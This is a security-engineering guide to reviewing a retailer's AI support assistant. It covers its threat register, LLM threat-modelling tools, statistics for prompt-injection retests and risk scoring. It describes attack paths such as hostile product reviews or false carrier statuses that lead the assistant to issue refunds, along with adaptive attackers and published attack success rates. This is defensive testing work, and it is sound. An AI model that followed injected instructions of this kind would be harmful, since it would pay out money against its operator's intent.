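| Carrier's results to refund | New path | Date and fixed status only | Put instructions in the driver's notes; send a false "lost" status | Carrier engineer | Reduce; accept false statuses until 31 March |
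| Saved notes to refund | New path | Fixed fields, none affecting refunds | Try to save free text | Memory engineer | Reduce |
| Web chat to order record | New model | Code checks who owns the order | Ask for another customer's order | Orders engineer | Keep the control |
| Any source to redirecting a parcel | Five new paths | None that leaves the tool useful | Confirm that the credential can't redirect | Product owner | Remove the feature |
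| Any source to an image in a reply | Chat window no longer shows images | Plain text only | Try to make the live window load an image | Website engineer | Retire; reopen if images return |

A real register would name people instead of jobs. The grid covers only tools, so it never included the image entry, but that entry still belongs in the register. The team retires it only after testing the live chat window, because the code that displays images might still be present and controlled by a setting.

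In step 8, the head of customer support and someone from finance sign off on the remaining risks. One such risk is that the carrier's system wrongly reports a parcel as lost and the assistant refunds it. The warehouse check limits that loss to £100 an order. Trail of Bits advises having a response ready for any risk that the owner can't mitigate. If this happened, the carrier engineer would disconnect the server, and the assistant would send customers to the tracking page until the carrier fixed the fault.

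### How reviews go wrong

Many organisations seem never to reach a second review. The practitioners Verreydt and colleagues interviewed in 2022 and 2023 overwhelmingly agreed that threat models need periodic reassessment, but for most, threat modelling remained a one-time activity. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021) found that organisations often fail to update the threat models of computer-controlled equipment after modifying it.

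Teams that do hold reviews can run into several problems.

**The diagram no longer matches the deployed system.** One of the Dutch practitioners said the documentation they received was "almost never up-to-date", and resented spending the start of each session correcting it. People tend to draw the system they meant to build rather than the one they deployed. The retailer can check its diagram by tracing one real conversation from the logs along its arrows. If the logs show a call to a tool that has no arrow, the diagram is wrong.

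**The list only grows.** Teams hesitate to delete entries because it feels risky. If the retailer added one source and one capability in each of the next four quarters without removing any, its grid would grow from 25 paths to 81, too many to examine carefully in an afternoon. The team can merge entries that share a control and a test, as it did with the five redirection paths, and move retired entries to a separate file with the condition for reopening them. A lack of incidents isn't a reason to retire an entry because, as Kohnfelder and Shostack point out, severe flaws can go unnoticed for years when no attacker has looked for them.

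Trail of Bits asks teams to record why they accepted a risk, but doesn't ask for an end date. Without one, a decision made for a £100 refund limit still applies when the limit rises to £500. An acceptance should lapse on a fixed date, or earlier if a named condition changes, such as the refund limit or the list of tools. When it lapses, the person who signed it has to decide again whether to accept the risk. If nobody decides, the feature should go back to its safer setting.

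**The team copies last quarter's answers.** This is tempting when most rows look the same, but controls that were once adequate "can silently become stale" (*Securing Computer-Use Agents*, 2026), and copied answers won't show that. The register should accept a new "last checked" date only with a link to a new test record. The facilitator can also pick three unchanged entries at random and ask someone who hasn't seen the old answers to work them out again.

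A compulsory review can make copying more likely. Several of the Dutch practitioners opposed making threat modelling mandatory because teams would then tick boxes or stop writing things down. But teams rarely revisited their models when threat modelling depended on their willingness and the product owner's priorities. The retailer should make the review compulsory and keep the paperwork small. A full review that produces three changed rows and two good tests is better than one that produces 25 reworded rows.

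Findings can also go unresolved because everyone assumes another team will deal with them. Giving each finding a named owner and a deadline helps, but only if someone checks the deadlines before the next review.

### What language models can do in a review

Several research groups have built tools that use language models to write threat models. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) extends STRIDE with a category for attacks on AI agents and trains models to find threats in diagrams. *Auspex* (2025) describes a JPMorgan Chase tool whose prompts are based on the working methods of the bank's experts. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) trains models on banking designs to name threats and the official security controls that address them.

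Other studies focus on measurement. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) ran their own tool, ThreMoLIA, on two applications with deliberate flaws. In *ACSE-Eval*, Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025) compared six general-purpose models on cloud systems that experts had already analysed.

| Study | Test set | Result | Missed threats | False alarms |
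|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamov and colleagues | 2 applications with 70 known flaws | Best settings covered 65 flaws | 5 of 70 | Not counted |
| *Auspex* | 8 real banking systems | Experts accepted 161 of 246 threats | Not measured | 85 of 246 (35%) |
| Munshi and colleagues | 100 cloud designs | Best recall 98.7% by STRIDE category, 49.9% by attack technique | About half, by technique | Not part of this score |
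| *ThreatModeling-LLM* | 10 banking designs | Precision and recall of 0.73, but for control codes | Not counted | Not counted |
| Bandara and colleagues | About 1,200 synthetic records, a sixth of them for testing | Training curves and example outputs | Not reported | Not reported |

The test by Adamov and colleagues comes closest to what a reviewer needs to know. They gave ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, diagrams and descriptions but no list of flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if any of the tool's threats described it or the condition that made it exploitable. ThreMoLIA covered all 7 flaws in a cloud application. In a bank application, it covered 46 of 63 from the data-flow diagram alone, and 58 when the researchers merged two runs that had more documentation. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which uses a fixed library of threats, covered 4 flaws in the cloud application and 35 in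 the bank application. The Microsoft tool missed all 10 flaws in the bank's AI support assistant, so the retailer shouldn't rely on it alone.

A tool that writes more threats has more chances to match a flaw, and this test doesn't penalize useless ones. Both applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to make that less of a problem. The researchers also built one of the two tools they compared.

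*Auspex* has the best figures on false alarms. Eight experts each judged the tool's output for a system that they had already analysed by hand. They rejected 85 threats in all, about 11 per system, but they had rated 16 of those 85 as realistic, which suggests that the two questions confused some of them. If dismissing a false alarm takes ten minutes, dismissing 11 takes less than two hours, which the retailer could spare every quarter. A missed threat could do far more harm, but the bank couldn't count missed threats because its experts' own threat models followed no common standard.

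The highest score in the table is the least informative, because STRIDE has only six categories and a model that lists all six every time can't miss one. When Munshi and colleagues scored the models on specific techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, the best model identified only half.

*ThreatModeling-LLM* judged the threats themselves only by how closely their wording resembled the reference answers. The versions it compared scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on this measure, so a high score is weak evidence of quality. Microsoft's tool supplied the reference threats, and a model trained to imitate it may well miss the same AI threats. Bandara and colleagues call ASTRIDE accurate, but they report no accuracy figure for the records they set aside for testing. Their training curves also showed signs that the model was overfitting, or partly memorising its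 examples.

LLM-based tools have done less well in comparisons with human analysts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two biometric authentication systems. The tools performed poorly overall and were particularly bad at finding the threats that experts found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (Zelenskiy and Sadovykh, 2025) tested three LLMs on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The LLMs suggested some plausible threats that weren't on the list, but their output was shallower and less reliable than the experts' work.

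Smaller models can struggle to classify a threat even when someone else has found it. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) gave eight smaller models descriptions of six threats to 5G networks and asked only for the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better but were still unreliable, and extra training on security or telecommunications didn't consistently help.

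The newest model in the table, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so current models would probably score higher. But none of these tests includes an existing register, which is where a quarterly review starts. A tool could score well on every test in the table and still miss the retailer's most useful discovery that quarter, which was that saved memory had undermined an old entry about email.

#### Dividing the steps

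In step 2, a model can explain to someone who doesn't read code what a changed line does, but it shouldn't replace file-comparison software.

Models can also draft diagrams for step 3. *Code2UML* (2026) had agents draw diagrams from the source code of 12 projects. The agents had some trouble producing valid context diagrams, and the automatic scores didn't measure whether engineers found the results useful. *Agentic Generation and Evolution of Knowledge Models* (2026) proposes agents that regularly compare the intended design with the running system and report differences such as undocumented dependencies. These reports would help with outdated diagrams if someone reads them.

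Listing the paths in step 4 only requires working through the combinations. For step 5, a model can compare every old entry with every difference and suggest which assumptions might have failed. Each suggestion refers to a particular entry, so it is quick to check. The model can also draft tests for step 6.

It makes sense for the retailer's team to fill in the grid before anyone opens the model's version, so that people do their own thinking first. In the pilot for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), 41 participants judged whether threats were real. Those with advice from a language model reported more false threats, and all of them had taken the first advice it gave. The groups were small. Most participants were also new to security, and professionals may be more sceptical.

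*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that pauses to ask an expert whether its threats make sense and are ranked properly, which are false and which are missing. The expert's answers matter because a panel of language models rated the system's threats at only 0.63 to 0.68 out of 1 and found 29% of its links to known attack techniques defensible. The system also produced an average of 240 attack steps per application, and a register that long is likely to go unread.

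People should still decide how to treat risks and which ones to accept. A model can set out the options and their likely costs, but the retailer needs someone who is accountable for any loss and has the authority to switch off a feature that customers like.

The reviewing model is itself an LLM application with untrusted sources. It would read the carrier's tool descriptions, product reviews and reports of new attacks, and any of them could contain text that leads it to call a path safe. The retailer should let it suggest changes to the register, but not make them or mark a test as passed.

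## Retesting defences and rescoring risks

One entry in the retailer's register covers the path from product reviews to refunds. The note beside it says to post hostile reviews on a trial copy. Two testers could follow that note and come back with different answers, so the team needs to settle five things first:

| Part of the test | Product reviews to refunds |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A refund to a customer who only asked a question about a product |
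| Access | A shopper's account that can post reviews and chat; no view of the system prompt or the logs |
| Attempt budget | 20 fixed wordings, run ten times each, then 100 attempts by an attacker who can revise the text |
| Success condition | The trial payment system records a refund |
| Matching legitimate test | The same conversations with a harmless review, plus genuine refund requests that should still go through |

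The trial copy uses the same model version, prompts, tools and limits as the live application, but its payment system records refunds without paying them. The tester resets the copy before each attempt, because a note saved in attempt 12 could otherwise affect attempt 13. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests web-browsing agents this way, starting every run from the same checkpoint. A verifier written in advance then checks the agent's answer, the changed state of the system, or both.

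The tester should judge a refund attack by whether the system recorded a refund, because the model can announce a refund without calling the tool, or decline politely and call it anyway. The tester should also record every refund that the model requested and the code refused. Those attacks failed, but if they become more common after a model change, the application is relying more on the code to stop attacks that the model used to refuse.

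A test attack can have a harmless goal. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describes attempts to make models call harmless, unrelated tools, such as one that logs a blood-pressure reading while the user is booking a tutor. A model may refuse to steal because it recognises theft, but still follow instructions in a tool result. A harmless goal tests only whether the model follows those instructions.

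The legitimate test matters because a defence that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Chen and colleagues paired each attacked page with a copy that lacked only the injection. The best general-purpose model they tried as a detector, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14–15% of the clean copies. At that rate, a detector would interrupt nearly 300 of the retailer's 2,000 daily conversations. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports the share of legitimate tasks completed separately from the share wrongly blocked, which helps because an assistant can also fail to complete a task without blocking it.

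Testing a detector alone isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when asked separately.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The team reruns the 20 fixed wordings unchanged every quarter as a regression set. This takes little effort and shows whether an attack that used to fail now works, but it reveals very little about attacks that nobody has written down yet.

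Chen and colleagues first replayed injections, mostly ones found on real websites, against seven models on 1,024 tasks, and between 0.49% and 4.00% succeeded. They then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, with one model analysing each failure and another rewriting the attack. Success rates rose to between 31% and 95%.

Fixed sets of attacks also become less useful as suppliers train their models on published ones. The retailer should keep its own set private and add any adaptive attack that works.

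NIST draws the same lesson from its early experiments on hijacking agents, that evaluations need to be adaptive. But the result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the defence. The Google DeepMind study shows how badly this can mislead a team that upgrades both at once. These are the shares of 100 scenarios in which the model withstood 150 attempts:

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
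|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% |

Suppose the retailer tested Gemini 3.7 Flash last quarter with the weaker attacker, and tests Gemini 3.8 Flash this quarter with the stronger one. Resistance appears to fall from 70% to 34%, even though the new model did slightly better against both attackers (a difference of three scenarios in 100 could easily be chance). Someone will probably propose going back to the old model. The retailer can compare the models fairly by running this quarter's attacker against last quarter's model too, while the supplier still offers it. The test record should include the attacking model, its budget and the feedback it received.

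The success rates of adaptive attacks also vary between runs on an unchanged system. *Divide and Inject* (2026) repeated two kinds of adaptive search three times each on four models, and the success rates had standard deviations of 0.7 to 5.8 percentage points. A difference of three or four points between two quarterly searches is therefore weak evidence that the system's security has changed.

### What a given number of attempts can show

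Suppose 300 independent attempts produce no refund. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts is (1 − *p*)^300. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If no attack succeeds in a small test, the true success rate could still be well above zero. Its upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. For no successes in 40 runs, *DefenseComposer* (2026) uses the Wilson interval and gives an upper bound of 8.8%, slightly higher than the 7.5% from the approximation. Small tests of legitimate work are also imprecise, because one changed outcome in 40 moves the completion rate by 2.5 percentage points.

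An upper bound of 1% per attempt can still leave a substantial risk when attackers can retry. At a 1% success rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For 20 attempts, it is about 18%.

Suppose the retailer runs its 200 fixed attempts on both versions of its model. The old version pays two refunds (1%) and the new one pays eight (4%). The new rate is four times the old one, but the comparison rests on only ten refunds. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to +6.8 percentage points (using Newcombe's method, as in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*). The new version is probably worse, but the test hasn't established it.

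Twice as many attempts at the same rates would give 4 in 400 and 16 in 400, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. The team should set the number of attempts before it starts, because adding more only when it dislikes the result makes it more likely to get the result it wants.

Comparing more paths also makes a false alarm more likely. If a team compares 20 paths, and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64%. Holm's correction, which the same paper uses, limits this risk by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

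A team can act on failures before it has statistical proof. Reading eight transcripts takes half an hour and may well show what went wrong. Where code is supposed to block an attack path completely, a single successful attack is enough to show a bug, such as when the assistant refunds an order that belongs to someone else.

### Why attempts are often not independent

All those calculations assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, which is seldom true in practice. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (the developer's description of a new model and its tests) for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance, eight would have reached 79%, and 200 would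 have succeeded practically every time. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were easy to break and others resisted almost anything.

Repeating the same text creates the same problem. Suppose the 300 failed attempts were 30 wordings, run ten times each. If runs of one wording tend to turn out alike, they carry less information than 300 separate wordings would. Statisticians estimate the effective number of attempts as

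*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of runs, *m* the number of runs per wording, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. With ρ at 1 they are worth 30, and the bound is 9.5%. When every attempt fails, the data can't show which value of ρ is right. It is usually better to try more wordings and repeat each one less.

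Each adaptive attempt builds on the last, so the attempts are not independent. For these, the team should report the share of scenarios broken within a stated number of attempts rather than a rate per attempt.

The retailer should also check which wordings produced its eight refunds. Eight wordings may have produced one each, or a single wording may have produced all eight in its ten runs. In the second case, the 4% average would not match the success rate of any wording, and an attacker who found the one that worked would use it every time.

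### Current results across models

*FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, covers the most models. It takes tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic office work, and adds attacks modelled on ones that PromptArmor's researchers had found. Across the original 21 models, 34.9% of attacks succeeded. The latest table has 22 models, with attack success rates from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The rates for GPT-6 Astra (7.6%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (10.0%) each have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the order of those two could be chance.

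The margins of error may be too narrow. PromptArmor's note "k=5" presumably means five runs of each scenario. All the published rates fit 210 runs per model, which would be 42 scenarios. If the five runs of a scenario always agreed, the margin for a model near 50% would be about 15 points instead of the stated 7. The true margin is probably between those two figures.

Developers' own figures tend to be lower. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 2.3%. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Gray Swan also ran a public competition, designed with government institutes and several AI developers, in which people made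 more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing, and no model resisted every attempt.

| Test | Who ran it | Budget and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FrontierBreach* | PromptArmor | Long office tasks | 2.4% (Gemini 4 Carbon) to 91.4% (Grok 4.5) |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Mostly Perplexity | Up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 web tasks | 31% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 95% (Kimi K2) |
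| Agent swarms | Google DeepMind | Up to 320 attempts on each of 100 short tool tasks | 34% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 99% (four models) |
| Opus 5 browser test | Anthropic | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 interface test | Anthropic | 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |

It is tempting to read down the last column and pick a model. Gemini 3.6 Flash shows why that would be a mistake, because its rate depends almost entirely on the test:

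| Test of Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Published automated attack, with Google's outside defences on | 2.5% (2 of 80) |
| DeepMind's adaptive attack with up to 25 queries, on the same 80 scenarios and with the same defences | 7.5% (6 of 80) |
| *FrontierBreach* | 22.4% |
| DeepMind's strongest attacker with up to 320 attempts, outside defences off | 99% |

The tests differ in the attacker, the budget, the defences, the tasks and what counts as success. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on 41% of tasks where the goal was to change its answer, but on only 8% of those that required changing something in the application. The second figure is closer to the retailer's refund problem, and it can't be seen in a single overall rate. Results can vary even when one developer tests one model. VentureBeat reports that the attack that often succeeded on Opus 4.6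 in a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

The testers also have different interests in the results. Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell models and benefit from low attack success rates, although the DeepMind researchers published very high rates for some of their own models. PromptArmor sells security and advertises its test as having the highest success rates against leading models. Perplexity makes a browser with an AI agent, and its researchers trained a detector that came first on the benchmark they had built. Testers have plenty of room to get a favourable result through their choice of scenarios and defences, though this doesn't make their numbers wrong.

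A fair comparison changes only the model and keeps the tools, tasks, attacker and budget the same. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, presents an adaptive method that isolates one variable in this way, from a study of 14 models. The retailer can do the same on a small scale. Published rates are good enough for choosing a shortlist of three models, but the retailer will then learn more from 200 attempts on its own assistant than from any published ranking.

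### Turning results into a risk score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi use version 3.1 for their healthcare assistant. Exploitability, *E*, is a product of four factors:

*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*AV* reflects whether the attacker can work over a network, *AC* how complex the attack is, *PR* what privileges it needs, and *UI* whether someone else has to take part. In the simple case, impact is 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)), where *C*, *I* and *A* are the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score is exploitability plus impact, rounded up and capped at 10.

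In the retailer's path, the attacker works over the network (0.85) and the attack has low complexity (0.77). It requires an ordinary account (0.62) and a customer who asks about the product (0.62). These values give *E* = 2.07. A low impact on integrity (0.22) adds 1.41, bringing the score to 3.5.

The only natural place for a test result in this formula is attack complexity, which is either low or high. If the team rated it high because 96% of attempts fail, the score would drop to 2.6. Success rates of 1% and 4% would probably get the same rating.

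OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for traits of agents, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory. It suits the retailer's assistant better in one respect, since saved memory would raise the score. But the adjustment doesn't account for how often an attack on the assistant works.

Nagaraja and Bahsi use attack-defence trees, with the attacker's goal at the root, the steps towards it on the branches, and controls beside the steps they hinder. They give each step the CVSS exploitability score of a similar published vulnerability. A branch takes the highest score among its steps if the attacker needs only one of them, because the attacker will pick the easiest, and the lowest if the attacker needs them all. They factor in impact only once, at the root.

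In one worked example, the attacker wants to alter medical advice through prompt injection. The easiest of five ways to gain control of what reaches the model is hijacking a user's computer, which scores 3.89, as does the injection itself. With an impact of 3.60, the path scores 7.5.

The tree is most useful for comparing controls, each graded from 1 to 4 for cost. Strong multi-factor authentication (cost 3) cuts the score for stealing a user's login from 2.84 to 1.23, but on its own it doesn't lower the path's score, because hijacking the user's computer is still easier. Protective software on users' computers (cost 2) is cheaper and more effective here because it targets that easier step, lowering its score to 2.22. Under the tree's scoring rules, the path's score then falls to 2.84 and the overall score to 6.5.

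The numbers still rest on judgement, because the researchers decided which label authentication changes without measuring how much harder it makes the attack. A human approval step counts as user interaction, which would cut the exploitability of a step that scores 3.89 by about 27%, even if the person approves carelessly. Logs and alerts don't change the score, although they can greatly reduce a loss. A branch takes the highest score among its alternatives, so a second way in that is just as easy doesn't raise the score.

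In their companion study, Nagaraja and Bahsi multiply likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. Likelihood depends on how much technical skill and knowledge of the organisation's procedures the easiest attack route requires. This method is quick, and most managers understand it. But the steps on each scale aren't equal in size, so two risks with the same score may not be equally serious. A rare disaster (likelihood 2, impact 5) and a frequent nuisance (likelihood 5, impact 2) both score 10.

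Expected loss is the only one of these methods that uses a measured success rate directly. It multiplies how often something might happen by what it would cost.

### Rescoring reviews and refunds

Under the old limit of £100, a hostile review did most damage on something like a £90 coffee grinder. With the limit at £500, the attacker can choose a £450 espresso machine. For the path from reviews to refunds, the expected loss per quarter is:

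chance that someone posts a hostile review × conversations that retrieve it × success rate × loss per refund

The team guesses that there is a 10% chance of such a review. It also guesses that 100 conversations would retrieve the review, assuming 20 questions a day for the five days before someone notices. It uses the old model's success rate of 1%.

| Method | Before the limit rose | After |
|---|---|---|
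| CVSS | 3.5 | 3.5, or 5.7 if the scorer changes the impact from low to high |
| AIVSS | Builds on the 3.5 | Changes only if the CVSS score does |
| Attack-defence tree | *E* = 2.07 | *E* = 2.07; only the impact at the root can change |
| Likelihood × impact | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 3 = 6, if the team puts refunds above £100 in the next band |
| Expected loss | 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 × £90 = £9 | 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 × £450 = £45 |

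Expected loss rises fivefold, as it should, but the CVSS score may not change. The new model's success rate of 4% raises expected loss to £180. That last increase is uncertain because the test didn't firmly establish that the new model is worse.

The two guesses add much more uncertainty to the expected loss than the test results do. The 95% interval for eight successes in 200 runs is about 2% to 7.7%, roughly a factor of four. But the chance of a hostile review could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 50%, and anywhere from 20 to 1,000 conversations might retrieve it. Together, those two ranges span a factor of 1,250. The expected loss is about £4 a quarter with all the low values and about £17,000 with all the high ones, and another thousand test runs would barely narrow that range.

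All eight refunds may also have come from one wording. An attacker can try out wordings in a chat window and post the best one. If that wording worked eight times in ten, 100 conversations would cost £36,000, although the cap of £5,000 a day would limit the loss to £25,000 over five days. Multiplying by the 10% chance gives an expected loss of up to £2,500 instead of £180, from the same test result. The budget holder should see the £25,000 figure as well as the average, because a shop that can absorb £180 a quarter may not be able to absorb £25,000 in a week.

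The proposed warehouse check would hold refunds above £100 until the item has arrived, bringing the loss per refund back to about £90. On the central guesses, this would save £144 a quarter. If the extra warehouse work costs £500, the saving on this path alone doesn't justify the check, but the check also covers every other path to a refund and a good deal of ordinary fraud.

The team can also work out how many conversations would have to retrieve a hostile review for the check to pay for itself. At a 4% success rate, the check saves £14.40 for each such conversation, so it breaks even at about 35 a quarter. The central guess is ten. A team can reasonably disagree about which number is closer, but by the next quarterly review it can search the logs for retrieved reviews that try to instruct the assistant, and replace the guess with a count.

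## Is three months the right interval?

The retailer reviews its threat model every three months mainly because the rest of the business runs on a quarterly schedule. Whether that interval is sensible depends on how fast the assistant changes, how much harm an unreviewed change could do and how much work a review takes. The retailer is legally free to choose the interval.

### What laws and standards require

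Six documents bear on the question. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from a European standards body, covers AI systems of all kinds. It grew out of the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and has nearly the same wording. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* catalogues safeguards, including control RA-3, which covers risk assessment. Section 500.9 of the *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* binds financial companies regulated by New York State. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, is for businesses that handle payment cards, such as the retailer. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces with its latest amendments, applies to AI systems the Act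 classes as high-risk.

| Document | Scheduled review | Review after a change |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI and UK government | "regular reviews and updates" | "when a new setting or configuration option is implemented or updated" |
| NIST, RA-3 | At a frequency the organisation chooses | "when there are significant changes" |
| New York, Section 500.9 | "at a minimum annually" | When a change materially alters the company's cyber risk |
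| PCI Security Standards Council | Every 12 months, for the analyses that justify how often a business performs a control | When the payment systems change significantly, the business confirms again which systems the standard covers |
| European Commission, Article 9 | "regular systematic review and updating" | Part of a "continuous iterative process" |

None of them sets a three-month interval for threat models, so quarterly review is a management convention. Only New York's sets a fixed maximum interval for a full risk assessment, which is one year.

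The card industry's three-month rule applies to vulnerability scans, which are automated searches for known flaws. These scans can't show whether a hostile product review could lead to a refund. The PCI Security Standards Council's *For vulnerability scans, what is meant by "quarterly"* gives 90 days as the longest acceptable gap between scans and states that a business must also scan after any significant change.

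The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is the closest thing to official support for a quarterly threat model. The UK government commissioned Sotiropoulos, a security architect, to write it as an explanation of its code. In the guide, "regularly" can mean continuous, daily or weekly action where the risk is high, and quarterly or annual action where it is lower. A team that relies on the guide to justify a quarterly review is therefore treating its application as lower-risk, which may be hard to defend for an assistant that pays out money.

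The ETSI standard and the UK code are also stricter about changes than about schedules. They recommend regular reviews (developers "should" do them) but require threat modelling after a setting is added or changed (developers "shall" do it). A company that held a review every quarter but ignored changes in between would still break the requirement.

Article 9 has no practical force yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. A shop's support assistant probably won't count as high-risk anyway.

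### What the interval costs

Suppose changes to the assistant arrive at a steady rate and nobody examines them until the next review. If reviews are *T* days apart, each change waits between 0 and *T* days, depending on when it arrives. The average wait is *T*/2, or about 45 days for quarterly reviews.

Let *C* be the cost of one review, *r* the number of changes a day, and *c* the expected loss from leaving one change unreviewed for a day. Reviews cost *C*/*T* a day. On average *rT*/2 changes are waiting at any moment, and together they cost *rcT*/2 a day. The total daily cost is

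*C*/*T* + *rcT*/2

Longer intervals shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*C*/*T*² + *rc*/2, is zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*C*/(*rc*))

If a review costs £10,000, a change arrives every ten days (*r* = 0.1) and each unreviewed change costs £50 a day, the cheapest interval is √4,000, or about 63 days.

| Days between reviews | Average wait (days) | Reviews, per day | Waiting, per day | Total per day |
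|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | £714 | £35 | £749 |
| 30 | 15 | £333 | £75 | £408 |
| 63 | 32 | £158 | £158 | £316 |
| 90 | 45 | £111 | £225 | £336 |
| 365 | 183 | £27 | £913 | £940 |

The exact interval matters little if it is close to the cheapest one, 63 days. Quarterly reviews cost only 6% more than reviews at that interval, while annual reviews cost about three times as much and fortnightly reviews more than twice as much.

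The inputs matter more, and *c* is the hardest to estimate. The retailer's central estimate for the path from product reviews to refunds was an expected loss of £180 a quarter, or £2 a day. If a typical unreviewed change cost that much, the cheapest interval would be 316 days. At the top of the retailer's range, £17,000 a quarter, it would be about a month. The retailer can count its changes more easily. It made five last quarter, which gives an interval of 85 days if *c* is £50. This is close to a quarter only because someone chose £50 as the value of *c*.

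The model also leaves out several things:

- **Changes differ in danger.** A new refund tool and a new greeting count the same in *r*. The average wait of 45 days is tolerable for the greeting and alarming for the tool.
- **Changes combine.** Saved memory became a route to refunds because the assistant also read email. If losses grow with the number of combinations, long intervals are worse than the formula suggests.
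- **Changes come in bursts.** A shop that reviews in October and rushes out new features in November leaves them unexamined through Christmas.
- **Reviews miss things.** The student teams that Scandariato and colleagues studied found 36% of the threats on average. If each quarterly review had a separate 36% chance of finding a given problem, the average problem would wait about 205 days instead of 45. In practice the same team may miss the same problem every time, so a better review could help more than an extra one.
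- **Part of the cost doesn't depend on the schedule.** Each change takes about as long to examine whenever the team gets to it. Only the fixed cost belongs in the formula, such as rerunning the standard tests and getting everyone into a room. If that is £4,000 of the £10,000, the cheapest interval falls from 63 days to 40.

### How quickly attackers and organisations act

In May 2026, New York's financial regulator warned companies about new AI models that "amplify the potency, scale, and speed of identifying vulnerabilities and exploits". According to the law firm Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), the regulator wants companies to update their risk assessments and consider whether they need to find and repair flaws faster. The regulator's letters create no new rules, but it has cited earlier letters when settling enforcement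 cases.

Sidley doesn't report how many days a company has before attackers exploit a new flaw, but reporting deadlines give a rough idea of what lawmakers consider urgent. Constantin reports that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now gives manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team of a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. European lawmakers evidently thought even a week was too long to wait. However, these deadlines don't measure how fast attackers move, and they apply to makers of products rather than to a shop that uses one.

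An average wait of 45 days is too long for a flaw that attackers already exploit, and so is the 15-day average that monthly reviews would give. Markovic's figures on the rise in disclosures support the same conclusion. The retailer should therefore check new flaws against its installed packages every day and apply urgent updates without waiting for a review, rather than rely on more frequent threat modelling meetings.

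Attackers don't need to wait for anyone to publish a flaw before trying prompt injection, so they can start as soon as a new tool goes live. The safest time to review the retailer's own changes is before launch, and no fixed interval guarantees a review then.

Most organisations seem to update their threat models much less often than any of these schedules require. Most of the Dutch practitioners whom Verreydt and colleagues interviewed treated threat modelling as a one-time activity. There seems to be no larger or newer survey of how often organisations update their threat models.

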